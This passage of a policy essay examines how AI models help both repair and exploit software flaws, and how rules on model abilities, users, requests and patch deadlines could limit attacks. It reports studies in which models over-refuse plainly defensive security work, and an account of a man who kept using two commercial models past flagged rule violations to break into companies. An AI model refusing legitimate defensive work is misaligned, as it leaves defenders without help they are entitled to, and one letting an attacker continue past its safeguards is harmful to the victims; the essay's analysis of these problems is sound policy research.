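A cruder option is to write patches with a model that is too weak to write difficult exploits. Trail of Bits came second in DARPA's competition while avoiding the most advanced reasoning models. Claude Code fixed 16 of 19 Java flaws using Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. Opus 4.5, a larger Anthropic model of the same generation, wrote no exploits in the Firefox test. The Firefox flaws were probably harder than the Java ones, but this loose comparison suggests that a model can be fairly good at repair before it becomes dangerous to well-defended software. Using a weaker model wouldn't protect easy targets, since Fang and colleagues found that even GPT-4 could exploit many web flaws. Defenders would also have to make their most difficult repairs without the best available model.

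Some security work needs hardly any skill at attacking software, including the move to safer languages and stronger built-in defences that Xiao and colleagues recommend. Google says that CodeMender can rewrite existing code to remove whole classes of flaw. This doesn't require triggering a particular flaw, and an attacker learns much less from a rewrite of thousands of lines than from a one-line fix. Developers still need to check that the new code behaves like the old, which is slow for a large program. A safe language also doesn't prevent mistakes such as letting one customer read another's files.

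### Separating by output

A company that runs a model on its own servers can let it attack software internally and give the customer only a patch. The customer benefits from a strong check without receiving an exploit. That seems a real improvement on handing over everything the model produces, but a patch alone can reveal a lot about the flaw it fixes.

Suppose a customer runs such a service on Lantern's code before the developers know about the caption flaw. The service returns a one-line fix, which reveals a flaw on every user's machine. The customer can now start building a zero-day exploit, although the service never showed them an attack. The tests that come with some patches can reveal even more. A patch-only service is therefore much safer if it sends its results only to the software's maintainers, as OSS-Fuzz does.

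A developer can also let the model confirm a bug by crashing the program but not by building a working exploit. DARPA's competition worked this way, and Google's patching pipeline does too, which shows that many bugs can be repaired without exploits. The restriction works best for memory errors in well-defended programs, where building an attack is much harder than causing a crash. It does little for a flaw that lets outsiders run commands, because a convincing demonstration has to run a command, which is already an exploit.

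If the AI stops at a crash without writing an exploit, defenders will have more trouble deciding what to fix than fixing it, because a maintainer with hundreds of reports can't tell from crashes alone which bugs are dangerous. The service might be able to build and run an exploit privately and tell the maintainer only that it worked.

Many companies instead rely on the model to refuse requests for exploits while helping with repairs. Saebo and colleagues tested how well ten models make this distinction. They counted analysing a flaw and writing a level 1 or 2 proof of concept as safe, and anything closer to an attack as risky. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The other two helped with some risky requests and were poor at telling dangerous proofs of concept from harmless ones.

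The researchers did not ask the models to write patches, which may be easier to recognise as harmless. But *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) suggests that models sometimes refuse plainly defensive work too. It examined 2,390 real requests from a US student competition in which teams defend computer networks. Models refused requests containing words associated with attacks 2.72 times as often as neutrally worded requests with the same meaning. They refused 43.8% of requests to help make a system more secure. When students explained that they had permission, the models refused more often.

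*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging requests by how much the answer would help attack and defence, not by their topic. That should avoid some foolish refusals, but no rule will remove the difficult cases. When the experts working with Saebo and colleagues rated the same proof of concept, two of them disagreed about whether it was safe or risky about 18% of the time, and a model trained on their judgements would reproduce that disagreement.

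Overcautious refusals also send defenders to other models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. According to Saebo and colleagues, Hugging Face's staff then asked leading models for help with defensive work, were refused, and switched to open-weight models. The three open-weight models in CyberDualEval rarely refused. Among the tasks whose results the researchers could check, they succeeded on 62–68% of the safe ones and 59–64% of the risky ones. Anyone can run such models privately, so limits on output protect mainly against people who need or prefer a closed model.

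### Separating by user and by timing

The same proof of concept can be routine for Lantern's developers and dangerous in a stranger's hands, so it makes sense for a service to check who is requesting it. Some AI companies give vetted users more freedom. A repair service could check whether the customer maintains the code, which is narrower than judging a person's intentions. OSS-Fuzz already works with enrolled projects and reports its findings privately.

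This is harder for a general-purpose coding agent. Anyone can copy open-source code, so an attacker can put Lantern's code in a new account and ask for repairs as if it were their own. The service would have to recognise the copy while still serving the many companies that legitimately maintain modified versions of open-source programs. The problem is easier with private code, since outsiders usually don't have it.

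Timing best separates repair from attack when developers fix a flaw before release, because nobody has installed the faulty version yet. Lantern's developers could let an AI attack the new code as hard as it can, fix whatever it finds, and publish only the fixed version. Claude and Codex Security already examine changes as programmers make them. Checking code before release doesn't help with flaws in software that people already use.

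For those flaws, an AI company can give defenders a strong model before everyone else has one. The head start lasts only until a rival's model or an open-weight model is as capable. If Cheng and colleagues' forecast was right, defenders who received Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have had a lead of seven to fourteen months. In the first seven months, open-source projects patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

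## What follows for rules on dual-use cyber AI

Anthropic chose which defenders would get Mythos Preview first. In June 2026 the US government began making such decisions too, using its export controls on dual-use goods. A government that wants to limit AI-assisted attacks could regulate what a model can do, who uses it, what they ask it for, or how quickly fixes reach people's machines. Rules about the speed of fixes get less attention, but they are the only ones that protect a machine regardless of which model the attacker has.

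### What "dual-use" means

In export control, a dual-use item has both civilian and military uses, like a machine tool that can shape parts for cars or missiles. Governments mostly allow trade in these items but require a licence for some sales, so that officials can ask who is buying and why. In AI policy, the term has come to cover almost anything that can both help and harm. President Biden's 2023 order on AI defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by whether it could help people find and exploit vulnerabilities automatically, and the definition covered models whose developers had added safeguards. In AGORA, a database of AI policies, the entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists the order as defunct.

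A licence is useful when officials can withhold an item and question its buyer. They usually can't do either with patch diffing, because anyone can get both versions of the software, and comparing them produces knowledge of what changed.

Suppose three people compare the old and new versions of Lantern on 28 March. An attacker wants to break into the hospital, an engineer at a firewall company wants to block malicious photos, and the hospital's administrator wants to know whether the update can wait. All three need to learn which routine changed and what a malicious photo could do. The engineer may then build an exploit to test the blocking rule, as Graham's team did for the Blaster flaw. The engineer's work and the attacker's can look identical until somebody attacks a real machine.

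The danger also fades as users install the patch. An explanation of Lantern's fix could do real harm in the first week and very little once nearly everyone has updated. But an item stays on a control list until officials decide to remove it.

### The Wassenaar precedent

Governments have tried to control hacking tools as dual-use goods before. In 2013 the 41 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, agreed to control tools for "intrusion software". This roughly means software that gets past a computer's protections to take data or run an outsider's instructions. Members worried about companies selling spying tools to repressive governments. The controls covered systems for creating, delivering and directing such software, and the technology for developing it.

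The 2013 Wassenaar controls on technology for developing intrusion software also applied to defenders, because a researcher's notes on how to exploit a flaw are such technology. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015, security companies including Symantec and FireEye objected. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reports that they complained that the definition covered ordinary security products, which also hook into other programs and change how they run. The control on development technology would have covered proofs of concept too. The department withdrew the proposal. In 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told the industry that the United States would not implement the 2013 controls and would ask other members to change them, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States*.

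In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added clarifications to protect vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response, as Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist who took part in the talks, described in The Hill. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) reported that people who share information across borders for either purpose do not need a licence. The US version, which took effect in 2022, includes the same exemption but is complicated enough that the Commerce Department published long answers to common questions, as Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* notes.

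The exemption is a good model for AI rules because it depends on purpose and recipient, so it works even when a defensive exploit looks the same as an offensive one. A researcher can send a working exploit for Lantern to its developers abroad so that they can fix the flaw, but may need a licence to sell the same file to a spyware company.

Wassenaar's exemption fits patch diffing less well. Its definition of vulnerability disclosure covers work with the people responsible for fixing a flaw, but the vendor has already fixed the flaw by the time anyone can compare versions. A firewall engineer who sends an exploit to a colleague abroad to test a blocking rule isn't clearly disclosing a vulnerability or responding to an incident. An AI rule that copied the exemption would also need to list detection and prioritizing updates as protected work.

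The other weakness was that members took four years to fix their wording and the United States took just over eight to put a version into force. In 2026, AI models went from barely being able to write exploits to writing them for Windows and Chrome within a few months, so an AI rule would need the exemption in its first version.

### Rules about what a model can do

The best reason to base a rule on a model's abilities is that officials can test them before anyone has misused the model. In mid-2026, such a rule could also have been narrow. Of the nine models that Lee and Brumley tested on Chrome's engine, only Mythos Preview regularly turned flaws into full exploits, so a threshold at that level would have exempted most models.

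President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 sets a threshold of this kind. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may voluntarily work with officials to choose those partners. By its own terms, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

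Ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence anyway, under export-control law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department's letter to Anthropic covered the Mythos and Fable models and applied to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's strongest model, and Fable 5 was a version for the public with more safeguards. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the licence requirement as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

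Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not tell which of Fable's users were American, so it shut off both models for everyone. On 26 June the department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, according to a letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos* (Reddie, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

The controls kept the models from defenders as well as attackers. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access days later. It also argues that restricting a model just before release does nothing to slow the development of the next one.

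A fixed threshold will also become outdated. Models get better at exploiting flaws as they get better at programming, so more and more ordinary coding assistants will cross it. Officials would then have to restrict tools that millions of programmers use or keep raising the threshold. A threshold set for attacks on browsers would also miss attackers with easier targets, such as the PaperCut attacker, whose agents ran on a DeepSeek model.

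### Rules about who may use a model

A company that checks its users can give defenders a strong model while withholding it from everyone else. Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing, which began with a small group of companies. Libatique reports in *Australia gets AI tool too dangerous for public release* that Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations in 15 countries in June. OpenAI likewise offers selected researchers a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, through the Daybreak programme, according to Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet*.

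Patch the Planet, which OpenAI launched in June as part of Daybreak, adds human experts. Engineers from Trail of Bits use GPT-5.5-Cyber to look for flaws in open-source projects such as Python and curl. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the engineers check every finding by hand before a maintainer sees it, then help write and test the patch. Maintainers decide which patches to ship and how to disclose the flaws. They can also use some OpenAI products for free, though access to Codex Security is conditional.

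This addresses the shortage of people to check and fix flaws, which has held up Glasswing's open-source work. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the engineers submitted 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) and 51 issue reports across 19 projects in the first week. They were holding back many other findings until the projects were ready to disclose them. That caution matters because a pull request on a public project lets anyone read a fix before users can install it.

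An episode from May suggests how much early access can achieve. OpenAI's staff found a flaw in Firefox while testing GPT-5.5, and Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers demonstrate new attacks. OpenAI says that five of the six registered Firefox entries were withdrawn because of the patch. If that is right, several teams had been relying on the same flaw, and one patch blocked all their attacks. This account comes from the company whose model found the flaw, but no one successfully attacked Firefox at the contest.

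Critics object that programmes like these let a few firms decide who gets protected. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute made the general case in early 2026, before Glasswing began, in *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI*. The essay argues that for about fifteen years the technology industry has left security largely to giants such as Google and Apple because they could afford it, though they had only a weak incentive to protect the open software that everyone shares. After Heartbleed, a flaw found in 2014 that exposed much of the web's encrypted traffic, large companies paid into a fund for the project that maintained the flawed software, but the money came in response to the crisis and did not last. West wants steadier funding, and testing by people independent of the AI companies.

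Glasswing and Patch the Planet both help volunteers who could not pay for this work, but the companies can end them at any time, and Trail of Bits has committed to an "initial surge". Chatham House expects that a "trusted partners" scheme limited to certain countries would increase fears of a security gap between countries with access and those without.

Still, giving everyone Mythos Preview in April would also have helped attackers, and it would not have given volunteer projects more time to deal with the results. The criticism is stronger as an argument about who should choose the partners and pay for repairs. A public body could choose partners using published criteria, pay for repairs, and give priority to hospitals and small utilities that no AI company has a commercial reason to pick. Trump's order moves slightly in this direction by telling federal agencies to help rural hospitals,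 community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

### Rules about requests

A company can also leave a model open to everyone and have it refuse dangerous requests. Ordinary users then don't have to verify their identity, and defenders who need only an explanation of a patch can still get one. OpenAI's default filters stopped every exploit-writing attempt in the test by Wang and colleagues, though nobody tried to bypass them.

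*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a man in Addis Ababa who used two commercial models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. The security firm OALABS obtained his working files. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten violations of their rules, and he could continue each time. Uren does not conclude that safeguards are useless. A legitimate tester and a criminal can make the same request, so an AI company needs to know something about the user to tell them apart.

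Refusals also work only as long as the user has no alternative. Willison reports that one model's refusal in August did not prevent similar work with another model.

A company could refuse to write exploits for recently patched flaws but help with older ones, since the danger fades over time. But the firewall engineer also needs an exploit in the first few days, because a blocking rule is most useful before most people have installed the patch. A rule about requests would therefore also need some check on the user, at least for new patches.

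### What open-weight models change

Rules about abilities, users and requests all depend on a company controlling the model. Nobody controls an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards.

By the end of April, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, had warned that researchers had used inexpensive open-weight models to reproduce many of Mythos Preview's techniques for finding flaws. It told organisations to stop assuming that attackers would be many months behind the best models. The agency also pointed out that good supporting software, which plans tasks and checks results, can get strong results from widely available AI tools. A government that tests a model without such software may therefore underestimate what attackers can do with it.

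Uren draws the strongest conclusion, calling the attempt to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and urging governments to focus on protecting computers. The evidence supports this for easy targets. Cheap models can exploit many web software flaws given only the fix, and the attackers in Google's November report ran some of their models on their own machines.

The conclusion was premature for well-defended software. The Australian warning was about finding flaws, and Uren's own example, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.5, was weaker than its commercial rivals at finding and exploiting them. A later version, Kimi K2.6, exploited none of the Chrome flaws in Lee and Brumley's test, while Mythos Preview exploited nearly half. So in mid-2026, restricting the strongest models still denied attackers capabilities they could not get from a model they could download.

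Access rules give defenders time, and the value of that time depends on how they use it. Suppose Mythos Preview gives defenders a lead of just over a year, the longest that Cheng and colleagues' forecast allows. In that time, at the pace of Glasswing's first seven months, open-source projects would patch less than a quarter of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them by November. Many users would still have to install those patches. If a government restricts a model without also speeding up repairs, most of the known flaws will still be unpatched when the lead ends.

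### Rules about how quickly fixes reach machines

A patched machine is safe from the flaw regardless of which AI model the attacker used or whether they learned of the flaw from a patch, a rumour or a search. This is the best argument for regulating how quickly organisations install patches. The main objection is that many organisations cannot patch much faster without breaking their systems.

The clearest current example is the directive that CISA (2026) issued to US federal civilian agencies on 10 June. It cites AI as one reason to patch quickly, because AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes. For each flaw, agencies must consider whether the affected system is exposed to the public, whether attackers are known to have used the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control they would gain.

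The answers determine whether an agency has 3, 14 or 60 days to patch or can wait for the next system upgrade, according to 陳 (2026) in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, an article on the Taiwanese news site iThome. The three days include weekends, and an agency that can't patch in time can meet the deadline by switching the system off or taking it off the internet. Agencies also have to check some systems for signs that an attacker got in before the patch.

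The exposure formula shows roughly what such deadlines could achieve. The table assumes that somebody has an exploit 12 hours after release, that the unpatched share would otherwise halve every seven days, and that every remaining machine gets the patch on the day of the deadline.

| Deadline, counted from release | Average exposure |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6 days |
| Day 14 | 7.1 days |
| Day 8 | 5.0 days |
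| **Day 3** | **2.1 days** |

The three-day deadline cuts exposure by more than three-quarters, while the 14-day deadline cuts it by only about a quarter, because most of the exposure comes early.

Agencies will often start counting the three days late. The combinations of answers that 陳 describes for that deadline all include known attacks, so agencies may have to wait until somebody catches an attacker using the flaw. PHP2Shell shows the risk of waiting. PHP released its patches on 21 October. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reported on 27 October that agencies had until that Thursday, the 29th. GreyNoise saw the first successful attack on its sensors on the 28th. A three-day limit counted from the release would have expired on the 24th.

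CISA wants agencies to save time by postponing less important patches. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA studied, only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Postponing patches makes sense while attackers use fewer than 2% of published flaws. But while a patch is postponed, attackers can compare the patched and unpatched versions to find the flaw, and Mythos Preview has already exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft rated as unlikely to be exploited. If AI lets attackers use a much larger share of flaws, letting 60% of them wait will become the weak part of the policy.

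Some experts doubt that agencies can meet the deadlines. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, told followers that three-day deadlines would be frequent and he was "dubious" about more than a hundred agencies meeting them. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic". The firm adds that the guidance does not address flaws that have no patch or flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them.

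A three-day patching deadline is risky because it leaves agencies little time to test. Human reviewers have rejected four in ten AI-written patches that passed the automatic checks. If a vendor ships such patches to agencies on this deadline, it could cause failures across the government, and administrators would then trust the next urgent update less.

The directive also requires agencies to identify and label all the systems they manage, including those exposed to the public. This requirement has drawn less notice than the deadlines but may help more. In the earlier example based on Qualys's data, the few machines that never got a patch accounted for most of the exposure. An inventory might find machines that their owners have forgotten and so would not patch by any deadline.

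The agencies' deadlines apply from 7 December 2026, and the government is extending the approach to its suppliers. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, brought its new rules forward from June 2027 to the same date. Cloud companies that still don't follow them after 7 March 2027 will lose their certification. Companies must assume, without evidence otherwise, that attackers can automate attacks on any flaw, which is a sensible default now that AI agents can adapt an exploit to hundreds of servers. They may put a temporary block on attacks instead of patching at once, so they can protect customers while they test the fix.

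### Rules that mostly move information

Other governments have also made rules about vulnerabilities, but many of them speed up reports and not repairs.

| Rule | What it asks for | Does it shorten installation? |
|---|---|---|
| US directive to agencies, deadlines from 7 December 2026 | Fixes within 3, 14 or 60 days, or at the next upgrade | **Yes**, on federal civilian systems |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties from 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw, and give more detail within 72 hours | Not directly |
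| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main duties from 11 December 2027 | Manufacturers fix flaws without delay and, where suitable, turn on automatic security updates by default | **Probably**, mainly on consumer products |
| China's vulnerability rules, since September 2021 | Vendors report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours | Not directly |
| GOLD EAGLE, a US clearinghouse, since July 2026 | Voluntary sharing and ranking of flaws and fixes | Indirectly at most |
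| British, Australian and New Zealand guidance, 2026 | Prompt or automatic updates, as advice | Only where organisations follow it |

The EU's reporting duty covers flaws that attackers are already using, so those attackers already know about them. Early warnings may help authorities protect likely victims, and manufacturers must also tell affected users what they can do. But the reports may describe flaws that have no patch yet, and more people see them than would under an ordinary embargo. If the EU's cybersecurity agency and 27 national response teams each had a 0.5% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 13%. The law reduces that risk by letting national authorities delay passing on sensitive reports.

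China's duty is much broader because it applies whether or not anyone has attacked. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the vendor has a fix, or give unpublished details to foreigners other than the vendor. These limits keep information from ordinary criminals, but the state receives details of unpatched flaws within two days. *Sleight of Hand* (Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, Atlantic Council, 2023) reported that the ministry shares them with bodies connected to China's main civilian intelligence service. A foreign hospital that uses the affected product may therefore face one additional capable attacker who knows about the flaw before a patch exists. The rules require vendors to repair flaws promptly and tell their users, but set no deadline for installing the fix.

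Although GOLD EAGLE is a voluntary clearinghouse, it could help maintainers release patches earlier. The White House (2026) says it collects reports of flaws from different industries, ranks them and reduces duplicate scanning. That could reduce duplicate reports, which are one of the things slowing maintainers down. But the clearinghouse would also hold details of many unpatched flaws in one place, making it an attractive target.

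The 2026 guidance mostly asks organisations to do sooner what they already knew they should do. Britain's NCSC tells them to start with systems on the edge of their networks and work inwards, and to use updates that need no restart, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* reports that the agency exempts safety-critical systems from automatic updating. *Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, says that AI leaves organisations less time to patch and advises them to assume that attackers will get in.

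The EU's main duties are more promising for getting patches installed because they fall on manufacturers, who can turn on automatic updates for millions of customers at once. Manufacturers are also allowed to withhold details of a fixed flaw until users have had a chance to install the patch, if publishing sooner would do more harm than good.

One of these duties could also help attackers. Manufacturers will have to ship security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. These smaller updates are quicker to test and less likely to annoy users, but they also contain fewer unrelated changes, which could make the fix easier to find. For software without public source code, AI tools have most often failed at finding the fix among all the changes.

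Suppose that mixing a fix with new features delays the first exploit until day 5, and that the unpatched share halves every seven days. Average exposure is then 6.2 days. If a separate security update lets someone build the exploit in 12 hours, average exposure falls only if the unpatched share halves in less than about 4.6 days. Phones that update overnight would easily be fast enough, but a factory that waits for its next maintenance date would not.
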